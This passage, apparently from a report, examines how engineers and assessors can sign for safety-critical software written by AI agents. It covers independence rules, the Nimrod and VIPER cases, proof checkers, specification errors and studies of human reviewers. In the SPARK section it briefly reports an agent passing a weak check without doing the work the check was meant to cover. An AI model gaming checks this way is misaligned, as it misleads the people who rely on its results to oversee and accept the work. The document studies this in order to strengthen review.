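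Leff also worries about independence. He points out that members of an ODA unit depend on the company for pay and promotion, and that management pressured Boeing's unit before the two 737 MAX crashes. This is a fair point about losing consultants, though company DERs have always been in the same position. The FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) lists a ban on interfering with unit members among the order's main changes. The larger change for someone relying on a signature is that a DER answers to the FAA for it personally, while a unit member signs within a system that the company runs and the FAA inspects.

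### Independent safety assessors

An assessor's authority usually comes from a standard or a contract. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires someone to judge whether a system is as safe as it needs to be. The more harm a failure could do, the more independent of the project that person must be.

| Possible harm | Minimum independence of the assessor |
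|---|---|
| Minor injury | A separate person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | A separate person or a separate department |
| Several deaths | A separate department or a separate organization |
| Very many deaths | A separate organization |

A similar scale applies to the development of the software itself. It is based on the software's safety integrity level, which runs from 1 to 4 according to how much the system's safety depends on the software. Where the table gives a choice, the more independent assessor is better if the design is complex or new, or if the developer has little experience with anything similar. Software written by AI agents would be new to most developers, so at the middle levels it should usually get the more independent assessor.

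In European railways, EN 50126 covers safety over the whole life of a system, EN 50129 covers electronic signaling, and EN 50716 has covered software since 2023, when it replaced EN 50128. A signaling supplier prepares a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. An independent assessor examines both the system and the safety case and writes a report. The railway's safety authority then decides whether to accept the system.

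The railway standard EN 50128 includes competence in the technology concerned, experience of safety work and recognition by a safety authority among its requirements for an assessor. The assessor must evaluate the development process, the testing and the competence of the project's staff before giving a professional opinion on whether the software is fit for its intended use.

#### Sampling the evidence

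No assessor can recheck everything in a large signaling project, so assessors commonly pick some hazards, such as two trains entering the same section of track. They trace each hazard through the documents to the requirement meant to prevent it, the code that implements the requirement, and the test that exercises the code. They also interview staff and watch some of the work. If they find problems in the sample, they take a larger one.

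Sampling is a poor way to find isolated mistakes. Suppose 10 of a project's 1,000 requirements are wrong and the assessor checks 50 requirements at random. There is about a 60% chance that the sample includes none of the wrong ones. Sampling is better at showing whether a team works carefully. If the team handled 50 requirements well, it probably handled the others similarly, because the same people followed the same procedures.

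#### Advice or approval

Assessors mostly advise. Under IEC 61508, they recommend accepting the system, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it. Under Regulation 402/2013, the EU law on railway risk assessment, the company proposing a change decides how to act on the assessor's conclusions, but it must justify and document any disagreement. The advice can still be hard to ignore, because a safety authority is unlikely to accept a signaling system whose assessor has recommended rejection.

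UK defense projects use independent safety auditors in much the same way, while Ministry of Defence (MOD) officials hold the formal safety responsibilities. The MOD's *SEP Leaflet 17/2023* (2025) gives a practical reason for not delegating those responsibilities to contractors. Internal policies bind contractors only as far as their contracts say so, so the ministry's procurement arm could not effectively hold a contractor to account for doing the job badly. An outside auditor can still be very influential, but the official who accepts the advice is accountable for the decision.

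### The Nimrod Review

The best-known failure of an independent adviser involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol plane, XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, said in a later speech that fuel leaking onto hot pipes caused the fire. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) also called the accident the largest loss of British service personnel in a single incident in theatre since the Falklands War.

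The fire started in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire protection. The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, but its safety case was recent. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser. Anyone who had properly examined the hot pipes and nearby fuel system could have found the danger. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

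BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but at the handover meetings in 2004 it gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The hazard that later destroyed XV230 was in the safety case, but nobody had assessed it properly, and the project team then classed it as tolerable. According to Haddon-Cave, many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

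Haddon-Cave also strongly criticised the people who were supposed to check the work. According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the project team gave the task to "a relatively junior person without adequate oversight or supervision". The team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully or otherwise check the company's work, failed to act as an "intelligent customer", and failed to appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case properly.

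That last failure helps explain QinetiQ's conduct. The company held the title of independent adviser but never established what the role required. It sent a poorly briefed representative to a crucial handover meeting, where its people did not ask intelligent questions. It then supported the sign-off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The Review described its approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant".

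QinetiQ was a separate organization from both BAE Systems and the ministry, which is the most independence IEC 61508 requires. That independence made no difference, because an adviser who hasn't read the reports has no judgment to contribute. The adviser's name on the paperwork can also make other people less careful. The project team could be reassured by QinetiQ's agreement, while QinetiQ could assume that the manufacturer knew its own aircraft.

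The Review criticized named people as well as organizations. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* counts ten people, from the ministry and both companies. Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (December 2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The recommendations led to an independent authority for military airworthiness and to "duty holders", named people who are personally accountable for the safety of the aircraft they operate. The Review also wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who use the equipment. AI models could easily have the opposite effect, because they can write long, fluent safety cases for aircraft that nobody has inspected.

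People wrote all the reports that QinetiQ left unread. Those people were available, and QinetiQ could have questioned them at the handover meetings. So it would be wrong to compare agent-written evidence with an ideal in which signers read everything and interview everyone, because signers have sometimes done neither.

### AI-generated code under existing rules

Most recent work by aviation regulators on AI concerns AI that runs as part of an aviation system. This is the main subject of the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance and the subject of the guidance on trustworthy AI that EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, proposed in November 2025. A typical problem is how to show that a neural network can recognize a runway reliably. But a program that an agent wrote may contain no AI. The ordinary software rules then apply to it, although they were written on the assumption that people would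 write the code.

IEC 61508 and EN 50128 both discourage using AI for "fault correction" in more critical software. This refers to systems that use AI to deal with faults while they are running, so it does not apply to using a coding agent to write and debug a program before release.

The handbook's rule on new or unproven technologies is probably the most relevant provision for a DER. The applicant has to raise such technologies with the FAA, which decides whether a DER should make the finding. The handbook doesn't define "unproven". A developer who used an agent to draft a few routines, with people reviewing them as usual, could reasonably argue that nothing about the project was new. That would be much harder to argue if agents had written the whole program and the developer wanted to submit a proof in place of tests. The draft handbook keeps the rule but adds that DERs can be useful on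 such projects, so the FAA evidently doesn't intend to exclude them from every project that uses new technology.

### What the signer can still rely on

#### Questioning the developer

IEC 61508 gives assessors access to everyone involved in the development. An assessor who finds something odd in braking code can ask the programmer about it, and a hesitant answer may be as informative as a good one. If an agent wrote the code, the model's answer may be correct but have little to do with how the code was written. A record of the agent's work, if the developer kept one, is more useful than that answer.

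The assessor can still ask the people who gave the agent its task what the system is for and which hazards they considered. These may be the most useful questions anyway. QinetiQ, for example, needed no explanation of the code to ask BAE Systems why so many hazards were still open.

For some questions, a proof can be better than an interview with the programmer. An assessor might want to know whether a signal can ever show green while the points beyond it are still moving, and a programmer could only have given an opinion. If the developer has a precise model of the signaling logic, the assessor can write the question as a theorem and ask for either a proof or a sequence of events in which the signal shows green too early. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's memory or candor, but the assessor has to know which question to ask, and the model has to match the real railway.

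#### Competence records

A railway assessor can look at a tester's training and past projects. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a set of test scores, but these describe how one version performed on other tasks, and the model may have changed since then. The assessor can still look at the training and past projects of the developer's staff. An assessor should probably look for experience in writing specifications and supervising agents, though few people will have much of it yet.

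The draft FAA handbook would not let DERs rely on an applicant's good record anyway, so formally a DER loses nothing when an agent does the work. An assessor who works by sampling loses more, because the reason to trust the 950 requirements outside the sample was that a competent team had worked on them in the same way as on the other 50. An agent may be consistent too, but its mistakes can be hard to predict from its successes, and it writes just as neatly when it is wrong. Until assessors have learned where agents tend to fail, they should probably take larger samples of agent-written work and include more of the rare and awkward situations.

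#### Separate people doing separate jobs

Machine authorship does the most damage to the separation of roles. Safety standards divide the work so that one person's misunderstanding doesn't spread through the whole project. The railway standards define separate roles for writing, testing and validating software, with stricter separation at higher integrity levels. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A software, 30 of which require someone other than an item's developer to verify it.

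Suppose a single model writes the specification, the code and the tests for a train's speed control, and misreads a limit of 80 miles per hour on part of the route as 80 kilometers per hour. The code enforces the wrong limit, the tests confirm it, and the proof succeeds. The assessor follows the requirement through the documents and finds that everything agrees. Separate human authors might have contradicted each other, and this kind of sampling mostly finds contradictions. If the model runs in three sessions, labeled "developer", "tester" and "validator", all three may misread the limit in the same way, even though an organization chart would show them as separate roles.

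The proof checker is an exception because it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model. DO-178C allows a tool to do the work of an independent human verifier, so there is precedent for counting the checker as an independent verifier. But someone else still has to compare the specification with the original request.

The developer can restore some of the separation by having a person write tests from that request without seeing the agent's specification. A model from a different company could also write them, although models with similar training may make similar mistakes. An assessor in a separate organization who uses the developer's model to read the evidence may also repeat the misreading, even though they satisfy the strictest row of the table. IEC 61508 measures independence by who manages and employs the assessor, so no one could notice the overlap unless the developer and the assessor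 both disclosed which models they used.

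## Relying on a proof that no person has read

The proof of a large program can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Nobody reads a proof that long from start to finish, and an AI agent can write one faster than anyone could read it. A person who signs for the program therefore has to rely on the proof checker.

It can be reasonable to rely on a proof that no person has read, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Checking only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. A small program can do that reliably, whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

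Even a small checker can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a recent soundness bug in Lean, the kind of bug that could let a false proof through. De Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean* (2026) that users can guard against such bugs by exporting a proof and checking it with a separate program. A false proof would then have to exploit a bug in each program.

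Many tools that report "verified" don't rely on a small kernel. They translate the code and its specification into logical formulas and send these to a solver, a program that decides whether a formula can be true. The solver usually returns an answer without a proof that anyone could check, so the signer is trusting a large program that changes often. Chip designers rely on similar tools before they sign off a design. Donaldson and his colleagues found bugs in several commercial ones, including some that led a tool to "prove" two different designs equivalent. The vendors have since fixed them, and Donaldson isn't fully convinced that such bugs do much harm in practice.

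### What the signer still has to confirm

A correct checker can also accept a worthless proof. Here is the infusion pump again, with a different program and the same theorem:

```
def dose (request limit : Nat) : Nat := request

axiom request_ok (request limit : Nat) : request ≤ limit

theorem dose_safe (request limit : Nat) :
    dose request limit ≤ limit := request_ok request limit
```

This pump delivers any requested dose, however large. Lean accepts the theorem because the `axiom` line makes it assume that every request is within the limit. That assumption is false, and Lean can prove anything from a false assumption. The signer can find the assumption without reading the proof, because the command `#print axioms dose_safe` lists every assumption behind the theorem, including `request_ok`.

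Before relying on a proof, a signer should confirm:

- which properties it establishes, since "verified" can mean that a program computes the right result or only that it doesn't crash;
- that nobody slipped in an unproved assumption, which might appear as `sorry` or `axiom` in Lean, `assume` or `admit` in the Rust verifier Verus, or `pragma Assume` in SPARK;
- that the proof doesn't leave out code that matters, because some tools let a programmer switch proof off for part of a program;
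- that someone other than the developer reran the checker, from a clean copy, on the exact version for release;
- what the trusted base contains, including the compiler, the hardware and the parsers that turn input files into the data the proof is about.

Some exclusions are legitimate. For example, code that communicates over a network usually has to stay outside the proof because the proof tool has no model of the network. The signer needs to know about the exclusion and find out what other evidence covers that code. It is easier to confirm which properties the developer proved than to decide whether they are the right ones, which depends on how well people read specifications.

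### Security software in SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes this kind of evidence for a substantial body of agent-written code. Philipp works for secunet, a German security company. The agents wrote cryptographic routines, a chat client, and software for several protocols, including TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, and SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. They wrote it in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof.

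The tool GNATprove analyzes SPARK programs. It breaks the claims about a program into proof obligations, which are small statements such as "this index never runs past the end of the array", and passes them to solvers. GNATprove discharged 49,280 obligations for the collection, meaning it found that they all hold.

The agent started from a published standard or a description in ordinary language. It wrote tests, then a contract for each routine stating what the routine requires and guarantees, and then the code. It ran the tests and GNATprove, and used the error messages to repair its work. The solvers could not prove two obligations, so the agent proved them in Isabelle, a proof assistant with a small kernel. A human supervisor set the direction, chose between alternatives the agent proposed, and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps. Philipp began with OpenAI's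 GPT-5.5 and switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality.

The total of 49,280 is impressive, but it doesn't show what the proofs cover, and that varied a lot across the collection:

| Part of the collection | What GNATprove established |
|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | The code computes the specified function |
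| Hash map (a data structure for lookups) | The code computes the specified function |
| Certificate authority | The parsing code follows the specified format; the code that handles signatures has no run-time errors |
| Post-quantum cryptography | No run-time errors |
| TLS 1.3, SSH and IKEv2 protocols | No run-time errors |

Run-time errors include arithmetic overflow, reading memory before anything has been stored there, and reading past the end of an array. Ruling them out is useful because attackers often exploit them. But an encryption routine that returned its input unchanged would have no run-time errors either. For the newest cryptography and every protocol, the proofs don't show whether the code does what it is supposed to do. A person also wrote the hash map, which accounts for 5,039 of the proof obligations, so about a tenth of the total doesn't concern agent-written code.

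#### The cost estimate

Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand. Three of the modules together needed about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model fees.

The factor of 40 comes from a single comparison. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a similar version of FrodoKEM, a post-quantum encryption scheme, while the agent's version took about six hours of supervision. Including the time for review and for preparing the agent's instructions lowers the factor to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. It involves one developer and one module, and the proof shows only that the module has no run-time errors. A more experienced developer would presumably have been faster. A factor of 40 is therefore too uncertain to use in a budget, but even a much smaller saving would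 make proofs affordable for many projects that could never have paid for them.

### The defects that survived

GNATprove proved every obligation, but the software still contained defects. One was in FrodoKEM, a scheme that comes in several sizes. Its message-encoding routine packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code passed both the proof and the tests for that size. Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published correct values, exposed the mistake at the larger sizes.

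The SSH defect is more instructive. Once two computers have agreed on a secret, each derives encryption keys by joining four pieces of data and hashing them. The agent swapped two of the pieces:

```
standard:  HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)
agent:     HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)
```

K is the shared secret, H is a digest of the opening exchange, and X is a letter that distinguishes one key from another. Changing their order produces an unrelated key. The code had no run-time errors, and GNATprove reported no problems because no contract specified the order. The opening handshake also appeared to work, since that stage doesn't use the derived keys. The mistake became apparent when the agent's program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, a widely used and independently written SSH program, and the packet decrypted to nonsense.

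Testing two copies of the agent's program against each other would have missed this error, because both would have derived the same wrong key. The SSH module had no known-answer tests either, so the test against OpenSSH was probably the only check in place that could have caught it. A successful exchange with an independently written program may give a signer better evidence about a protocol than thousands more discharged proof obligations.

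Proofs of this kind can't address timing. A program can encrypt correctly and still reveal its key, because some keys take slightly longer to process. Philipp used two measurement tools to look for such leaks and accepted code only if it passed both, but measurement can miss a leak that a proof about timing would rule out. The agent also sometimes passed a weak check without doing the work it was meant to check, and human review caught this.

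Philipp's list of what the proofs take for granted includes the unverified compiler, the source of random numbers, the code that handles network connections, and the tests. The agent wrote many of the tests, and nobody audited them separately, so a test could share a mistake with the code it was meant to check. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications. An agent would then have had to prove that its SSH keys followed the standard, and the swap would have shown up as a failed proof obligation.

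### Checking the solvers as well

Nearly all of those 49,280 results depend on solvers. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, tries to remove that dependence by having solvers produce a certificate that a small checker can confirm. A simple case has two statements, x and y, and four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A solver reports that no choice of true and false satisfies all four lines. Its certificate adds two steps, each with a note of which earlier lines to use. Step 5 uses lines 1 and 2 to show that x must be true. If x were false, line 1 would make y true and line 2 would fail. Step 6 uses lines 5, 3 and 4 to derive a contradiction. Since x is true, line 3 makes y true and line 4 fails. The checker only follows the notes and never searches for an argument, so it can be simple enough to prove correct. Certificates can be enormous in practice,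 and one in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 gigabytes.

AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, built the checkers, writing about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no person reviewed the code or the proofs. This practice departs considerably from Philipp's July paper, which concluded that engineers remain accountable for generated code and must be able to read and explain it.

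For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers with different tools, so a false certificate would have to pass both. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver answers used to verify 20 programs, in about the time the original verification took. Three were the new checkers and the other 17 were Philipp's own small examples, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on someone else's code.

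The project also found errors in five solvers and three proof checkers built by others. The solvers gave wrong answers, and the checkers accepted bad proofs. One of those checkers approves a "proof" that a formula has no solution even when the proof contains no argument and the formula has a solution. A signer should rerun a checker independently, but rerunning that one would only have produced the same wrong verdict.

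#### Parsers that no person read

A certificate applies to the problem as the checker's parser read it, which may differ from the problem in the file. A solver called Sundance ignored certain commands in its input and produced a valid proof about a different problem. The parsers in Philipp's system are therefore part of its trusted base, even though agents wrote them and no person has read them.

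Philipp considers this acceptable only because each parser either has a second, separately written version to compare it with or has been systematically tested with planted errors, and because the documentation names it. One parser has no second version. An independent review found no mistake in it, but the agents' tests missed 15 of 18 errors planted in it. Three of the missed errors could have led the system to accept false claims, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18.

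#### What independent review found

The most worrying failures were in the rules for confirming that each question sent to the solver matched the program being verified. The rules went through six independent reviews before Philipp froze them, and they failed four. Each time, the agents' own validation tool had reported complete success. In the fourth review, the reviewer built a file containing a symbol that two parsers split differently, and the system certified a false claim from start to finish. The agents fixed the fault, then compared the two parsers on two million test inputs and found no other disagreement.

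Planted errors showed that the agents had proved the checkers' reasoning correct, but not the step that prints the result. A version with two calls swapped still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The proofs now cover the choice of verdict, but the few lines that print it are still trusted without proof. In a later exercise with planted defects, the verified checker rejected every false certificate. The exercise also exposed six gaps in the ordinary scripts that enforced the project's rules, which the agents then closed.

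The reviewers were also AI agents. They worked in separate sessions, but almost all used the same model, so they may make the same mistakes, as Philipp acknowledges. The four failed reviews show that a fresh session can find what the first one missed, but they don't show how much every session missed.

A signer could ask any developer for a trust manifest like Philipp's. It lists every unproved assumption, trusted parser and unchecked tool behind a result, with a justification for each. A separate tool compares the list with the assumptions in the code and reports a failure if they differ. No outside party signs the manifests yet, and agents that can change files on the same machine could in principle change the manifest too.

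The manifest can't show that the theorem is strong enough. For example, the theorem about one of the checkers states only that whatever the checker accepts is true, so a checker that rejected everything would satisfy it.

### The VIPER dispute

Buyers and sellers were arguing about what a proof covers long before AI agents wrote proofs. In the 1980s, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed a microprocessor called VIPER for equipment whose failure could kill people. In *Hardware integrity*, Cullyer presented it as the first product of research on chips that engineers could prove functionally correct.

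The designers described VIPER at several levels, from an abstract specification down towards the circuits. Cohn (1987), in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor*, used proof software to show that the top two levels were equivalent. The proof did not cover the lower levels, as the report's subtitle, "the first level", indicated.

The sales effort was less careful. The ministry licensed Charter Technologies to market the technology from January 1988, and in April a minister told Parliament that he expected critical defense equipment to use VIPER from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). The laboratory and Charter claimed that the chip's design conformed to its formal specification. In May, Cohn wrote that this claim was misleading and that reading it as a guarantee against design failure "could have catastrophic results". Charter claimed that nobody showed it Cohn's report until mid-1989.

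By then Teknis, an Australian company, was building a A$12 million railway signaling and crossing system around the chip. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) relays a Computer Weekly report that Teknis threatened to sue the ministry and Charter for misrepresentation. A report for NASA had concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", and Cullyer, formerly the laboratory's chief scientist on the project, agreed with a draft. The ministry called the matter one of "interpretation of the words".

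Charter then sued the ministry. In May 1991, according to Hansard (1991), a minister told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about how far VIPER could be said to be "proved". He added that nobody had found an error in the design and that none of the ministry's safety-critical systems used the chip. He declined to say more because of the legal proceedings. Charter went into liquidation before a court could rule on what "proved" meant.

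Teknis was building a railway crossing and needed to know which steps between VIPER's specification and its silicon someone had proved, and which rested on tests or on an engineer's judgment. VIPER may well have been an excellent chip even so, and the minister had some grounds for calling it more rigorously documented and tested than its commercial rivals. Someone could easily create the same confusion about what has been proved in Philipp's collection by telling a customer that the SSH software is "formally verified" without adding that the proof covers only run-time errors.

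### Whether a proof needs readers

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made a well-known argument, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, that nobody should put much faith in an unread proof. They began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. The author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate it, generalize it and use it in their own work. People find mistakes along the way, though sometimes slowly. A flawed 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years.

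Proofs about programs get no such attention, because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to read. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the program matches its specification, but not how safe it is, within what limits it works, or what happens beyond them. De Millo and colleagues predicted that this message would never appear for a real program of any size.

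Two of their other objections are about specifications. People's wishes are informal, so the step from a wish to a formal specification can't be a proof. And a proof that a program matches its specification has value only if someone derived the two independently, but in practice, people who run into trouble adjust whichever of the two is easier to change.

The replies came quickly. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, wrote that he didn't believe "a general election" should decide whether a theorem is correct. He later commented on his *Letter to the Editor* that the paper made some excellent observations but had contrasted a reasonable engineering approach with the most naive version of verification. W. D. Maurer compared verifiers to compilers, which people trust without reading the machine code they produce.

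Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, quote both replies and distinguish two traditional roles of a proof, certifying that a statement is true and explaining why. A computer can take over the certifying and leave the explaining to people. They point to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. Mathematicians very much wanted to read it, but after three years the referees believed the proof and still could not check it thoroughly, so Hales began a project to check it by machine.

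The replies were right about certification. Checkers now verify proofs about operating systems and compilers, which De Millo and colleagues thought impossible. They also argued that every change to a program would mean starting its proof again from scratch, but Donaldson thinks this argument is much weaker now that AI models are getting better at repairing proofs.

Their account of how people come to believe things still applies to the checker. Mathematicians trust Lean's kernel because many people use it, look for bugs in it and fix the ones they find. People once scrutinized each proof, and now they scrutinize one program, which benefits every proof it checks. A checker that one team wrote last month for its own use hasn't earned that trust, even if it is just as small.

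The objection about independence is stronger now than it was in 1979, because a single agent may write the specification, the code and the proof. The SSH software shows that a program can then be marked "VERIFIED" and still not work.

### Who vouches for AI proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians also have to decide how far to trust AI-written proofs, though mistakes in them usually do less harm than mistakes at a railway crossing. No researcher can personally verify every result they build on. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck", and proof checkers help to ease it.

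On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of them within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, Xena reports, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Those three contained a sign error, the kind of error a proof checker catches.

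Lean code attached to a paper doesn't always prove what the paper announces. According to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, 290 results have Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems. A reader who took the passing code as proof of the main theorem would have made the same mistake as someone who took "verified" SSH software to be correct.

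*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Much of the remaining work is for people to understand the results and explain them to others. Scientific publishers generally refuse to list an AI model as an author, because an author has to answer for the work and a model can't. So people have to put their names to AI proofs submitted to a journal.

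Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes the process at one company, Axiom. Its AI translates a problem into Lean and finds a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. Human mathematicians then write the explanation that accompanies the formal proof. Because the AI did the translation, they must check that the Lean theorem states the problem they set out to solve, but they don't need to vouch for each step of the proof.

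## Checking that the specification says what was intended

When a proof checker has accepted the proof and the signer has confirmed what it covers, the largest job left is to read the specification, which may be only a few dozen lines long. The signer has to judge whether it matches what people wanted, because no proof can show that, and experiments suggest that people are worse at this than they think.

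### A level crossing that closes too late

Suppose AI agents write the controller for a level crossing, where a barrier stops road traffic while a train passes. A sensor detects each train as it enters the approach section, the stretch of track before the crossing. The agents' specification has one rule, in which the arrow means "if … then":

```
Rule 1:  always (train enters approach → controller sends lowering command)
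```

The agents prove that their code follows this rule, and the proof checker accepts the proof.

The approach section is 300 meters long. The fastest trains run at 40 meters per second, so they reach the crossing after 7.5 seconds, but the barrier needs 8 seconds to come down. For half a second, a train is on the crossing while the barrier is still moving. The code has no bug that the proof should have caught, because the controller sends the command at the right moment. But rule 1 concerns only the command, and the people who asked for the controller cared about the barrier.

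A reviewer who notices this might propose a different rule:

```
Rule 2:  always (train on crossing → barrier fully down)
```

This is better, but a controller that lowers the barrier on its first day and never raises it also satisfies rule 2. Agents could easily produce something like that, because any controller that opened the barrier fully would break the rule when a fast train came.

### How well people read specifications

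Both faults are easy to see in a one-line rule with an explanation underneath. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can find faults without that help in rules written in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for describing how things change over time. Their title, *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, states their verdict.

In one experiment, 62 adults saw a capture-the-flag game on a grid, with a specification for the blue team's moves. They decided whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue. If not, they said whether the specification allowed a losing plan or ruled out every plan. Each person judged 30 cases, after instruction and practice questions with feedback, and earned 67 cents per correct answer on top of a small fee.

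The average score was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about the valid specifications and usually wrong about the ones that allowed blue to lose, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. For a signer, accepting a specification that allows a disaster is a much worse mistake than rejecting a valid one.

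Neither translating the symbols into English nor drawing the specification as a decision tree significantly improved accuracy, although participants preferred the English. Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the field that covers such specifications and proofs. They scored only modestly higher, and they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. This is awkward for sign-off, because an expert's confidence often persuades other people.

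*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tested whether active learning, a standard teaching method, would improve people's performance. Accuracy averaged 65%, but people who got active learning, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than those who got none, so the teaching doesn't explain why accuracy was higher than in the earlier study.

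#### Misreading "always" and "until"

Rules 1 and 2 are in the style of linear temporal logic, a simpler notation whose main operators are "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". It looks as though it should read like English. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, who wrote *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), began to doubt this after two of them attended a research talk where a roboticist introducing the logic made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

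Students and researchers were asked to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The researchers all had some experience with the logic, and most worked at least partly in formal methods. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Participants | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
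| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". Without it, rule 1 would apply only at the moment the controller starts up, and the controller could ignore every later train. Many readers misread "until". In this logic, "the barrier stays up until a train enters" also means that a train will eventually enter. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 missed this at least once. On a line that might close, the claim that a train will eventually enter would be false, and agents could prove it only by assuming that trains keep coming forever.

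Participants did better at reading formulas than at writing them, which is mildly encouraging for a signer who reviews what an agent wrote. Greenman and colleagues also chose questions that had confused earlier students, so ordinary clauses should cause fewer errors. Still, the researchers they tested misread about one short formula in seven.

#### AI-written assertions and explanations

Writing a specification in a familiar notation doesn't ensure that people can check it correctly. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) studied 86 programmers who could all read Python, about two-thirds of them professional developers. The specifications were assertions, lines of Python that state what a function's result must satisfy. Each programmer saw ten short functions with one assertion apiece. AI models had written the assertions,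 and half of them were wrong.

Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases. The study found no evidence that more experienced programmers did better.

In the example with the most lopsided results, the function returns the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The wrong assertion doesn't remove duplicates from the first list. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right answer is a single 1, and the assertion rejects it. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion realized it was wrong, whereas 92% recognized the correct version. The wrong assertion would also accept a function that always returned an empty list, a flaw much like that of the pump that delivers nothing.

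Even accurate AI-written explanations didn't help significantly. Participants who read an explanation that left out part of the assertion were right 54% of the time, against 63% for those who had no explanation, and they were more confident. That difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but the difference from participants who read exact explanations was. Agents readily explain whatever they write, so a signer will often have an AI-written explanation but can't assume that it is complete.

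Ten other developers thought aloud as they worked. They did well when they could match each part of an assertion against the function's description. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

Other recent studies are more favorable to AI-written specifications, but they measured different things. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification notation for C programs rated one AI tool's specifications about as highly as the reference versions. However, a reader can rate a specification highly without noticing an error in it. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students wrote specifications in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and succeeded on 85.7% of the tasks when they had an AI tool. But the researchers had supplied tests that passed only if the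 specification was right, and a signer doesn't get such tests.

For Lean, the evidence so far concerns AI readers. In *SaltBench* (2026), an AI model read Lean code that it hadn't written and judged whether a given output was correct for a given input. All 137 answers that could be scored were right. However, the experimenters had fixed the correct answers in advance, and no such answer key exists for whether rule 1 suits the crossing. Hickey has planned an experiment, not yet run, in which software engineers and AI models will read specifications in Lean and in another logic. One specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory.

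#### Engineers at Bosch

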